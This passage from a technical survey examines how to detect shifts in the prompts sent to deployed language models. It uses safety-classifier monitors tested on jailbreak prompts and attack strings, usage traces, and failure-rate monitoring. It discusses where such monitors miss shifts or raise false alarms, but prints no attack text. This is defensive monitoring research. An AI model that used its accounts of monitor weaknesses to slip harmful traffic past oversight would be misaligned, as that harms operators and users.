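| Harmful prompts, paraphrased | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful passages in long texts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful prompts with attack strings | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

Jailbreak prompts are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Singlish is the mixed English of Singapore.

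Detecting the paraphrased prompts took more than twice as long with Llama Guard as with DeBERTa, but detecting the attack strings took less time. An operator who tested a monitor with one classifier therefore couldn't assume the same delay with another. Leong is confident that the order reverses but unsure how much this matters overall. The pairing of classifier and shift explains 18.6% of the variation in delay among the successful runs, but only 2% to 3% if the failed runs are counted as very long delays.

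### How large the shifts were

The detection rate provides little evidence about how well the method detects subtle changes, because Leong compared mostly harmful prompts with a harmless reference sample. In effect, the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100% between one prompt and the next. Safety classifiers are built to separate these two groups, so their scores changed a lot. A real change in traffic might raise the share of harmful prompts only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

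Some of the collections also mixed the intended shift with refusals by the model that Leong had asked to write the examples. In a manual check, refusals made up about 14% to 20% of the paraphrases and 20% to 30% of the Singlish examples. In a small rerun, removing the paraphrase refusals that Leong could identify changed the results little.

A bigger problem with the long texts was that the program cut each one to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers therefore read only the harmless text around the harmful passage. The monitor still raised an alarm within 25 to 47 prompts on average, but the unfamiliar format may have caused those alarms as much as the harmful content did.

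In another 20 runs, Leong inserted real jailbreak prompts from public collections after 500 harmless ones. The monitor detected 17 of the 20 shifts, after 32.6 prompts on average. The timing of the shift was still artificial, and there is no evidence that the jailbreak prompts were newer than the classifiers' training data.

### Harmless prompts from five sources

Leong's harmless prompts all came from one dataset, WildGuardMix, whereas live traffic is more varied. To see how much this matters, Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources and scored them with one classifier, DeBERTa:

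| Source | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 1,971 | 52% |
| OpenAssistant | 950 | 25% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 491 | 13% |
| Creative writing | 282 | 7% |
| Code | 74 | 2% |

With the original threshold, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although every prompt was harmless. After recalibration on representative traffic, it fell to 2.6%.

Creative writing was the main cause of the false alarms. DeBERTa gave 62% of the harmless creative prompts a score above 0.5, which counts as unsafe. Leong removed these before the test, but the scores of the remaining creative prompts were still distributed differently enough to trigger alarms. An operator can't remove such prompts from live traffic, so the original threshold would probably do even worse there. Code may also be underrepresented, because Leong planned for 15% and ended up with 2%.

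CUSUM's false-alarm rate on the mixed traffic rose to about 100% in one run, but from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong did not find out why the runs differed and makes no claim about whether CUSUM works on varied traffic.

The recovery to 2.6% is encouraging for an operator with varied traffic, but it doesn't show what happens when the mix changes. The five sources formed one fixed collection, which the new threshold suited. If the share of creative writing doubled during the school holidays, the operator would again have a threshold for the wrong mix. Recalibrating also raises the threshold in a case like this, which makes real shifts harder to detect.

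*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, raises the same concern. It uses the term "calibration transfer" for whether a threshold keeps its intended false-positive rate when harmless traffic changes. It warns that a detector can look well calibrated on curated prompts but have a very different false-positive rate on real chatbot traffic.

Detectors can perform poorly when the baseline also changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on model behavior in long conversations, rather than on inputs, and the dialogues meant to serve as a stable baseline deteriorated too. For one measure, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. The other measures met that target but detected at most 11% of the drifts within 33 turns.

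### Harmful prompts at a low rate

A monitor in live traffic would have to detect harmful prompts among a majority of harmless ones. Leong's best-known figures for this case come from simulated scores. The harmful prompts' scores came from a normal distribution truncated at the ends of the scale, with parameters based on DeBERTa's scores for the paraphrases.

| Detector | Smallest share found in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
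|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| Moving average | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

The moving average gives recent prompts more weight than older ones. Like CUSUM, it accumulates weak evidence over hundreds of prompts, while the KS monitor compares only the latest 100 with the reference sample. At a share of 12%, CUSUM detected the change in every stream, and the KS monitor detected it in 55%.

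The lowest share tested was 4%, so CUSUM's real limit may be lower. However, every detector started at the exact moment of the change, which a live monitor can't do, and the false-alarm rates were not quite equal (8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for the moving average).

Leong also reports results from measured scores, though not for CUSUM. In these streams, the share of paraphrased harmful prompts rose gradually over 50 prompts and then stayed level. When the final share was 15%, the KS monitor detected between 33% and 57% of the shifts, depending on how Leong set the threshold. When it was 30%, the monitor detected all of them. A betting method called a scan martingale did slightly better at the 15% share, detecting 60% of the shifts.

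On simulated scores for the same classifier, the order reversed, with the KS monitor ahead 83% to 40%. Simulated scores may therefore change which of two methods is better, so the CUSUM figures above need to be checked on measured scores before anyone relies on them.

The choice of reference sample can also determine which monitor performs better in a comparison. Leong first gave the KS monitor 100 reference scores and another betting test the average of 500. With a share of 30%, the other test detected all ten shifts and the KS monitor only four. When both used the same 500 scores, the KS monitor also detected all ten, and did so sooner (after 72 prompts instead of 123). Leong withdrew an earlier claim that the other test was better at finding weak signals.

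### Changes in the mix of topics

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested changes that are closer to a shift in the traffic mix. They studied language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news story. Each stream has 200 familiar items followed by 200 more, of which 25%, 50% or 100% come from a changed source. One kind of change keeps the same topics but makes their proportions unequal, with ratios of 10 or 100 to one.

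Detectors based on the model's confidence or on embeddings missed these changes. A simple test of the predicted topics found 95% to 99% of the changes. The test counts how often the model chooses each topic in a window of 50 items and compares the counts with the usual proportions. Saeed and colleagues set every threshold so that at most 5% of streams without a shift would trigger an alarm.

The embedding detector probably failed because it measured each item's distance from its nearest neighbors in a reference pool. The distance between a new sports story and the sports stories in the pool doesn't depend on how many new ones arrive. A method that compares whole distributions of embeddings, such as the cluster shares of Gupta and colleagues, should be able to detect the change in proportions.

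### Monitors that learn what to watch

The detectors so far all watch something that the researcher chose in advance. Zhou and colleagues instead let the monitor revise its choice as text arrives. Their method is a version of the e-detector, the betting method described earlier. Before each new text, the monitor:

1. estimates when a change might have happened;
2. trains a classifier to tell the texts before that point from those after it;
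3. bets that the classifier will give the next text a higher score than it gives the reference sample on average.

Once something has changed, the classifier gradually learns what, and its bets improve.

Zhou and colleagues tested several versions. One works on embeddings, and another on features that a second network extracts from them. A third uses GPT-4.1 mini to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averages the embedding and question versions. The researchers compared these versions with fixed monitors, each of which tracked one preset direction or distance in embedding space.

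In the first text experiment, the stream consisted of 50 restaurant reviews followed by up to 300 more. The share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. This change was much subtler than Leong's, because reviews that mention ambiance and reviews that don't were both common before and after it. The question-based monitor detected the change fastest, followed by the ensemble. The question-based monitor was only slightly slower than an idealized detector that was given the true direction of the change.

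Zhou and colleagues described the expected change in two sentences, and one of their fixed monitors tracked the direction given by the difference between the sentences' embeddings. This monitor was still slow to detect the change, so an operator who knows which topic to expect may do better to count how often it appears.

The second text experiment uses notes from an *AI scribe*, a program that drafts clinical notes, in a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The supplier updated the scribe's model on February 25, 2026. Zhou and colleagues built streams from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation is the set of edits a clinician made to a draft.

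Here the ensemble and the embedding monitor detected the change fastest, ahead of the question-based monitor. The update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, and embeddings pick up such broad changes quickly. The questions were better for explaining the change. For example, edits that removed unnecessary content became less common, and in one stream their share fell from 91% to 68%. Rheumatologists also said that the new drafts contained less unnecessary information.

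The change in outputs and edits was real and occurred in a deployed system, but the monitors did not track the consultations that the scribe received as input. The alarm also marked an improvement, so an operator who assumed that every alarm meant failure would have misread it.

### Whether thirty reference texts are enough

Zhou and colleagues used a reference sample of only 30 texts in every experiment. To check this choice, they simulated streams without a change and varied the sample size from 10 to 1,000. The average run length to false alarm was at or above its target in every setting except a sample of 10 with a target of 10,000 observations. Streams of unchanged restaurant reviews gave similarly good results for the monitors that don't use a language model.

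However, the experiments aimed for only around 300 observations between false alarms. That means one false alarm about every 12 days if each observation is an hourly batch, or one every seven seconds if each is a single prompt at T-Tech's volume.

Restaurant reviews are also much more alike than prompts to a general-purpose model. If 2% of normal prompts concern a topic, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. A monitor that bet on that topic would then win on ordinary traffic. For varied prompts, a much larger sample would be safer, as Leong's results with 100 and 500 scores also suggest.

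The question-based monitor cost $2.26 in model fees for a typical stream of reviews and $13.59 for a stream of clinical notes. A review stream had at most 350 reviews, so the fees came to at least 0.6 cents per review. At that price, monitoring all of T-Tech's 116 million monthly requests would cost about $700,000 a month, so an operator would have to monitor a small sample of prompts. The model that answers the questions must also stay the same, because an unannounced update to it could look like a change in the traffic.

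### What carries over to Bayesian detectors

A Bayesian detector also needs a representative background. Suppose it models harmless scores as a normal distribution with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.087, the spread that Leong measured for DeBERTa, and a harmless story scores 0.45. If the detector assumes that scores after a change are uniform between 0 and 1, this one score is about 140,000 times more likely under a change than under no change.

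If the background model allows 5% of harmless prompts to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the factor falls to 20, which the prior odds can easily outweigh. A Bayesian detector with a background model built from a single curated dataset could therefore have the same trouble with creative writing as the KS monitor did, or worse.

The run-length recursion is less exposed because it estimates the background from the stream. But its Gaussian version would still fit these scores badly, however much data the detector receives.

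The lesson about monitoring statistics carries over too, and Saeed and colleagues' topic counts would fit straight into the K-topics update described earlier.

Leong's delays do not generalize, because they depend heavily on how the KS monitor works. In a window of 100, each new prompt replaces 1% of the scores. In one test with DeBERTa, Leong used a threshold of 0.292. Even if every new prompt scored higher than every old one, the KS statistic would take roughly 30 prompts to reach that threshold, which is close to the delays in the table.

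A Bayesian detector updates the odds of a change after each prompt, so it does not have to wait for a window to fill. If the share of flagged prompts jumped from 2% to 90%, each flagged prompt would multiply those odds by 45. Three in a row would raise them from 1 to 1,000 to about 91 to 1.

The false-alarm rates don't apply to a Bayesian detector either, because a posterior probability alone doesn't control false alarms. But an operator could use Leong's procedure by running the detector on ordinary traffic and raising its threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

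None of these experiments tests whether a background-plus-anomaly model can tell a burst from a lasting change, which is its main appeal. In Leong's main experiment and those of Saeed et al. and Zhou et al., the new kind of text continues to the end of the stream. A direct test would also need bursts and a moving background. It would have to give every detector the same history, because Leong's comparison shows that the gain from an extra 400 reference scores can be mistaken for the gain from a better method.

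## What records of real language-model traffic show

Chen and Wu's simulation kept normal traffic constant between abrupt changes. Two kinds of public record show how much real traffic differs from this. *Serving traces* are logs of the requests that a company's models receive. They usually contain the time of each request and the lengths of the prompt and the reply, but no text. *Usage studies* sort samples of conversations by topic or purpose and report the share in each category.

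### Serving traces

An early trace, BurstGPT, covers 5.29 million requests over four months. Newer traces contain more than a billion each. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic from a global marketplace for models, and *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of traffic on a platform with thousands of models.

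| Trace | Requests | Daily cycle in total volume | Bursts | Change over longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.54 billion | Strong | Yes, but few for role-play and reasoning models | At most one month per model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.48 billion | None pronounced | Yes | Largest for small models |
| Nixon and colleagues | 6.12 billion | Yes, and a weekly one | Yes, and busy periods tend to persist | Volume rose and fell, and the leading models changed |

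These are mostly changes in volume, which affect some detectors and not others. If total traffic doubles and the share of coding prompts stays the same, a detector that counts coding prompts per hour will raise an alarm, but one that tracks their share won't.

Prompt and reply lengths suggest that the mix changes too. For one general-purpose model at Alibaba, the average prompt was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while the average reply was 18% shorter. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median reply shrank over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. Users who joined later also tended to send longer prompts.

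### Daily and weekly cycles

Usage studies show the mix of requests more directly. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), which develops the language model Claude, reported that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for advice about sleep peaked at around 5 a.m.

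A background model that leaves out the weekly cycle would raise a false alarm on its first Saturday. If its predicted share of personal use is 35% and the true share is 49%, about 170 independent conversations are enough, on average, to favor a change by a factor of 1,000. The periodic background models described earlier would suit this traffic.

Fitting a separate level for every hour of the week would not suit every service. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear daily cycle in their total volume to customers being spread around the world. *Prism* (2025) examines four traces from services that offer many models, and finds that a model's traffic at a given hour barely helps predict its traffic at the same hour the next day. Hourly levels fitted to such data would mostly reflect noise. An operator can check for this beforehand by correlating each hour's traffic with traffic at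 the same hour a day and a week later.

Operators can't safely use another provider's traffic as their background either. Zhang and colleagues sorted 100,000 requests by task, using a method from a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, another marketplace for models. Nearly half the requests were about science, and programming was one of the less common categories. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in February 2026, more than any other group. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference is far too large for both services to use the same background.

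### How a few customers can move the whole mix

For one of Alibaba's smaller models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests over two days. (A client can be a person or an application with many users.) Xiang and colleagues found that each large client behaved fairly consistently except in how many requests it sent, and that changes in those numbers explained much of the variation in the model's overall traffic. For example, the average prompt became shorter between midnight and morning as one large client with short prompts became more active.

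Suppose a single client sends 10% of all requests, all of them about coding, and coding makes up 10% of everyone else's requests. Coding's overall share is then 19%. Even if nobody else changes their behavior, the share rises to 26% if the client doubles its requests and falls to 10% if the client leaves. A one-off job would appear in the data as a short-lived anomaly, while a switch to another provider would appear as a changepoint.

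This concentration also weakens the assumption that prompts are independent. Millions of requests may reflect the decisions of a few dozen companies, so a topic's share of traffic can vary much more than it would if the requests were independent. Traffic to reasoning models was less concentrated, but 10 of one such model's 25,913 clients still sent half of the requests it received.

Requests from the same user can also arrive close together in a busy stream. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of the gaps between consecutive requests from the same user to the same model were under 0.1 seconds. The platform received an average of 194 requests a second, so only about 19 requests from all users would arrive in 0.1 seconds. Mixing many users' requests therefore separates related prompts less than one might expect, especially when programs send the requests.

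One remedy is to monitor each large client separately, so that only a change in a client's own content raises an alarm. At Alibaba, 29 detectors would have covered 90% of the requests in that two-day sample. But Xiang and colleagues measured how stable prompt lengths and timing were, not topics, so an operator would have to check whether topics are equally stable.

### Trends in what people ask for

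The mix also changes over months and years. An OpenAI study of more than 1.5 million chats found that the non-work share of ChatGPT conversations rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Product releases can add to such trends. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the release of a new image tool in April 2026, but their share had been rising since the start of the year. A statistical model that allows only abrupt changes or only gradual drift would describe this pattern poorly.

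Several studies use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat use over the study period. It also reports that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot took on more complex tasks, including some kinds of information work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one category of conversation among Australian WildChat users rose from 34% in January 2025 to 60% in June, and links the rise to more conversational and personal use.

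Work can also move between products of the same company. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August 2025 and risen by 14% in its API, which developers use to build Claude into other software. A monitor on either product would detect a change, even if the same programmers were doing much the same work.

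### How soon growth would cause an alarm

The March edition's figures also give a rough estimate of how long a fixed background would stay accurate. Personal use made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 42% in the week of February 5–12, 2026. Both samples covered seven days, so the weekly cycle can't explain the difference. The samples were about twelve weeks apart, so if the growth was steady, personal use gained about 0.58 percentage points a week.

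Suppose an operator fixes the background at 35% in November and classifies n random conversations each week. The operator raises an alarm when the weekly share is more than three standard errors above 35%, where

standard error = √(0.35 × 0.65 / n)

If the true share stayed at 35%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 14 years. With steady growth, an alarm comes much sooner:

| Conversations classified per week | Rise needed for an alarm | Week by which an alarm is more likely than not |
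|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 7th |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3rd |
| 100,000 | 0.45 points | 1st |

If the operator reset the background after each alarm and growth continued, a monitor with 10,000 conversations a week would raise another alarm about every three weeks. Under the same rule, the growth in non-work use of ChatGPT would trigger its first alarm in about the fourth week.

A low hazard wouldn't prevent these alarms. If 42% of 10,000 conversations are personal, the data are about 10⁴⁵ times more likely under a share of 42% than under 35%. The alarms are statistically correct, because the mix has changed, but an operator who gets one every few weeks from ordinary growth will probably stop investigating them.

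Some of this growth was seasonal. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. If the other uses had kept their relative sizes, that fall alone would have raised personal use from 35% to 38%. Anthropic also points to an influx of more casual users from around February. Removing the three points due to the fall in coursework would delay the alarm only slightly, to about the fourth week with 10,000 conversations. The operator would need a background that can move, which reduces sensitivity as described earlier.

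### A year of WildChat prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured changes in prompts and tested whether those changes affect models trained on earlier prompts. Using English WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, they paired training prompts with evaluation prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different region, making 192 pairs in total. The user groups were based on when users first appeared and how often they sent prompts.

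Seegmiller and Preum measured similarity with *MAUVE*, which sorts embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in two samples. A value close to 1 means the samples are very similar, and a value close to 0 means there is barely any overlap. As a baseline, they compared 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection.

They then tested the effect on performance in four steps:

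1. Fine-tune a small model on the training prompts, together with the replies that OpenAI's models had given.
2. Fine-tune a rival from the same base model on prompts that match the evaluation set. For a later period, the rival's training data run up to and include that period.
3. Have both models answer 100 evaluation prompts that neither has trained on.
4. Ask GPT-4o which answer is better, with ties allowed.

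| Difference between training and evaluation prompts | Pairings | Average MAUVE | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | – | – | – |

Seegmiller and Preum's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average of the three percentages of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons and still give acceptable answers if the competing answers are slightly better each time.

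The effect was modest for later periods, which matter most for a deployed model. Excluding ties, the model with older training data lost 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. The gap tended to widen as the training data got older. This test may understate the effect of new prompts, because the other model's training data also included prompts from the older periods.

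The losses between user groups are harder to interpret. Models lost about twice as often across user groups as across time periods, even though the groups differed slightly less by MAUVE, so the size of the measured shift can't fully explain the losses. The study also didn't compare two models trained on different random samples of the same prompts, which would show how lopsided the results can be without any shift.

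The very low similarity between regions may partly reflect who happened to use WildChat in each region. Both published examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, so a few heavy users may have shaped that region's sample. One example from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to include only English.

The similarity scores are more useful for monitoring than the losses. Even with samples of only 1,000 prompts, the baseline scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the drop from 0.96 to 0.54 is far larger than sampling variation. Perplexity barely changed, which fits its weakness at detecting changes of topic. But the random samples mixed prompts from the whole period, so the baseline leaves out ordinary week-to-week variation. An alarm threshold based on it would be too strict for live traffic, so the operator would have to recalibrate it on representative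 traffic.

Seegmiller and Preum didn't measure whether a large general model makes more errors on later prompts. The models they fine-tuned had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each was trained on at most 10,000 WildChat prompts. A large general model is trained on a much wider range of text and tasks, so its performance may drop far less when its users change. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but that range of sizes is too narrow to show whether size helps.

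They didn't test a changepoint detector either, and their data would be a poor test of one. They kept only the first message of each conversation and removed repeated prompts, which would remove most copies of a viral riddle. They also used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so many attacks would be missing. The twelve "months" in the study are equal-sized groups of prompts in time order, so they can't show how quickly the mix of prompts changed in calendar time.

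### Tax day and the distillation campaigns

Anthropic has published an example of a harmless short-lived anomaly. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US deadline for tax returns, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed at about that level on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16. A detector with an anomaly model could classify this burst correctly once it ended, and an operator could add the date to the background in advance. A detector that learned the background only from the data would have just one earlier example from each year of traffic.

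Harmful episodes can be much harder to see in overall traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

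Anthropic noticed that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. Hundreds of accounts sent near-identical prompts that targeted the same few abilities, such as coding and tool use. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic then used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies to identify who was responsible.

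Anthropic's account mentions classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that look for coordination between accounts, but not changepoint methods. It also gives no start dates or durations, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay or tell whether the campaigns were brief enough to count as short-lived anomalies. Anthropic does say it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way.

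A changepoint detector on the overall mix might well have missed these campaigns. If a service handled 100 million exchanges a day, 13 million exchanges over two months would be about 0.2% of its traffic. The weekend shift in personal use is about 70 times as large. Monitoring each account separately might not have helped much either, because the average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and at least one network mixed these exchanges with requests from unrelated customers. The share of near-identical prompts across accounts would be a better statistic to monitor.

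Even that statistic would need a separate background for each model. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A newly released model has no record of normal traffic, so a detector that learned its background from launch week could have treated the campaign as normal.

### What outsiders cannot see

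No outsider can see a large provider's full input stream. Some of the serving traces cover every request, but none include the text. WildChat includes text, but only from people who agreed to share it. The public data also lack an agreed list of real changepoints and anomalies, so researchers can't use these data to calculate a detector's precision or recall on live prompts.

Providers publish summaries instead. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026, but it draws on a sample of messages and excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Anthropic's summaries are hard to combine into one series because the company has changed its sampling, its classifiers and the products it includes.

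Monthly figures also hide short events. If tax requests were eight times their usual level on two days in April and normal on the other 28, the monthly average would be about 47% above normal. A steady 47% rise throughout the month would produce the same average, so a burst and a lasting change can look identical in monthly data.

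## Whether a detected shift means the evaluation no longer holds

An alarm from an input monitor means that the prompts have changed, but the model's failure rate may not have. Saeed and colleagues studied models that choose from a list of options and found cases where either one changed without the other.

Their count of predicted topics nearly always detected the unequal topic proportions described earlier. But their smaller model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, classified about 90% of those stories correctly, compared with 78.5% of its ordinary test items. The ordinary items include harder tasks, so the higher accuracy on the stories doesn't mean that unequal topics helped. Still, an operator would not have benefited from withdrawing the model because of the alarm.

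Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining choice was wrong. The measure of input drift uses an embedding of the text to be classified, which stayed the same, and it marked none of these items as unfamiliar.

An input alarm is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for worse behavior. It is still a useful trigger because it needs little data. In the example from the first section, coding rises from 10% to 40% of prompts and the failure rate rises from 0.29% to 0.86%. Suppose the operator wants an average of at least a million observations between false alarms. The formula log γ / I then gives a delay of about 44 prompts for a detector that counts coding prompts, and about 3,800 graded replies for one that counts failures.

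### Reweighting the old results

After an alarm, an operator may be able to update the evaluation score without running new tests. Each evaluation prompt x gets a weight, as the calibration examples did in WATCH:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_eval(x)

Here p_eval(x) is the prompt's probability under the evaluation distribution and p_new(x) is its probability in current traffic. Multiplying each prompt's score by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate for the new mix, because p_eval cancels:

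Σ p_eval(x) × w(x) × s(x) = Σ p_new(x) × s(x)

Suppose the evaluation had 90,000 chats with 90 failures and 10,000 coding tasks with 200 failures. When traffic moves to 60% chat and 40% coding, each chat gets a weight of 2/3 and each coding task a weight of 4. The weighted number of failures is 60 + 800 = 860 per 100,000, or 0.86%, which is the correct rate for the new mix.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 50,000 here. The 100,000 old results therefore give an estimate roughly as precise as 50,000 results on prompts from the new mix would.

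The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each category has stayed the same. It also requires the evaluation to include every kind of prompt in the new traffic, because the weight is undefined when p_eval(x) is zero. Suppose 5% of traffic now comes from a voice assistant that the evaluation never covered, and the other 95% has a failure rate of 0.86%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.8%, depending on how often the model fails on voice requests. A program that left out the voice requests and rescaled the remaining weights would still give 0.86%.

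Very thin coverage is almost as bad. If ten of the 100,000 evaluation prompts were voice requests, each would get a weight of 500, and a single failure among them would add half a percentage point to the estimate.

### How estimated weights can collapse

With a dozen categories, each category's weight is its share of the new prompts divided by its share of the old ones. To capture finer differences, researchers often train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of being new, the prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

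Leong tried this on the four safety classifiers from the earlier detection experiments. The weights estimate the same ratio, but here they adjusted a *conformal prediction set* instead of an evaluation score. For each prompt, the set contains "safe", "unsafe", both labels or neither, and the system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. A threshold based on calibration prompts with known labels should give 90% *coverage*, meaning that the set includes the right label for 90% of prompts. Coverage falls when traffic shifts, and reweighting the calibration prompts should restore it.

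This partly worked for DeBERTa. On paraphrased harmful prompts, reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, compared with 91% before the shift. For the other three classifiers, the weights collapsed to a constant in all three kinds of shift that Leong tested. Llama Guard's coverage on the paraphrases fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%.

The collapse happens in four steps:

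1. Each embedding has between 768 and 4,096 components, but there are only a few hundred prompts. With so many components to combine, the classifier can separate the two samples perfectly.
2. It then gives every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight is close to zero.
3. The program limits weights to between 0.1 and 10, so every weight becomes 0.1.
4. Equal weights leave the relative importance of the calibration prompts unchanged.

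The program gives no error message, and the effective sample size is at its maximum of 300, which would normally be reassuring.

Leong also ran the procedure without a shift by splitting harmless prompts into two groups at random. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the classifier separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on but did no better than chance on other prompts. It had fitted noise, and 30% of the weights fell to the lower limit. DeBERTa's embeddings showed no collapse in this test, so the number of components, which is the same for both, doesn't fully explain it. Leong didn't run this control for Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

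Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 components using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 components, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights collapsed. Leong measured these gains only for the jailbreak prompts.

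Leong also points out serious flaws in the test. All the calibration prompts were harmless, while all the new prompts, including the refusals mentioned earlier, were labeled "harmful". This is the problem of inputs that the evaluation never covered, because no weighting of harmless prompts can show how often a classifier misses harmful ones. Some of the perfect separation may also have been correct.

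The higher coverage may also be less useful than it looks, because a set that contains both labels always includes the right one but makes the system abstain. Leong didn't measure how often this happened. Coverage for DeBERTa on the jailbreak prompts reached 98.5%, well above its level before the shift, which suggests that the adjustment can overshoot. The program also didn't correct for unequal sample sizes and gave each new prompt a fixed weight, so the usual theoretical guarantee doesn't apply. Leong argues that these choices affect the coverage figures but not the diagnosis of collapse.

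An operator can check for both problems by testing the classifier on prompts it wasn't trained on. If it still separates old prompts from new ones almost perfectly, the evaluation probably doesn't cover the new traffic and the operator needs new tests. If it separates them only on its training prompts, compression or broader categories may be enough.

### Monitoring failures directly

Another option is to grade a sample of replies and monitor the failure rate itself. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a method that Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022. The original method has three steps:

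1. Before release, grade a sample of outputs and calculate an upper confidence limit on the failure rate.
2. After release, grade a few outputs at each time step and calculate a lower confidence limit on the average failure rate since launch. This limit has to hold at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

The operator sets an upper limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and this limit holds however traffic changes from one step to the next. A seasonal shift of any size counts as normal if the average failure rate stays within the tolerance. This is a major advantage over the input detectors described earlier, which all need some restriction on how normal traffic changes.

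The method needs the graded outputs to be independent and to represent current traffic. It can also be slow to detect a rise in failures because it averages over the whole period since launch. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts for 1,000 steps and then on 20%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. Even with perfect knowledge of the failure rates, the average wouldn't pass 15% until after another 1,000 steps. A short burst of failures might never raise the average above 15%.

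The main cost is grading. Zhang and colleagues reduce it by having a second model, the judge, label many more outputs. In its simplest form, their estimate is

failure rate = judge's rate on ungraded outputs + (true rate − judge's rate) on graded outputs

Suppose the judge finds failures in 6% of the ungraded outputs. On the graded ones it finds 5%, but the true rate is 9%. The estimated failure rate is 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%. The term in brackets corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. A good judge makes the estimate less variable, which allows an earlier alarm. The method can also reduce the judge's influence, based on how well its past labels matched the true ones, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

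In the language-model experiment, a small model answered questions from several benchmarks, with one graded and 15 ungraded answers at each step. From step 200, the researchers added questions that another model had answered wrongly. The average failure rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised the alarm about 220 steps later, compared with about 250 steps for the method that used only graded answers.

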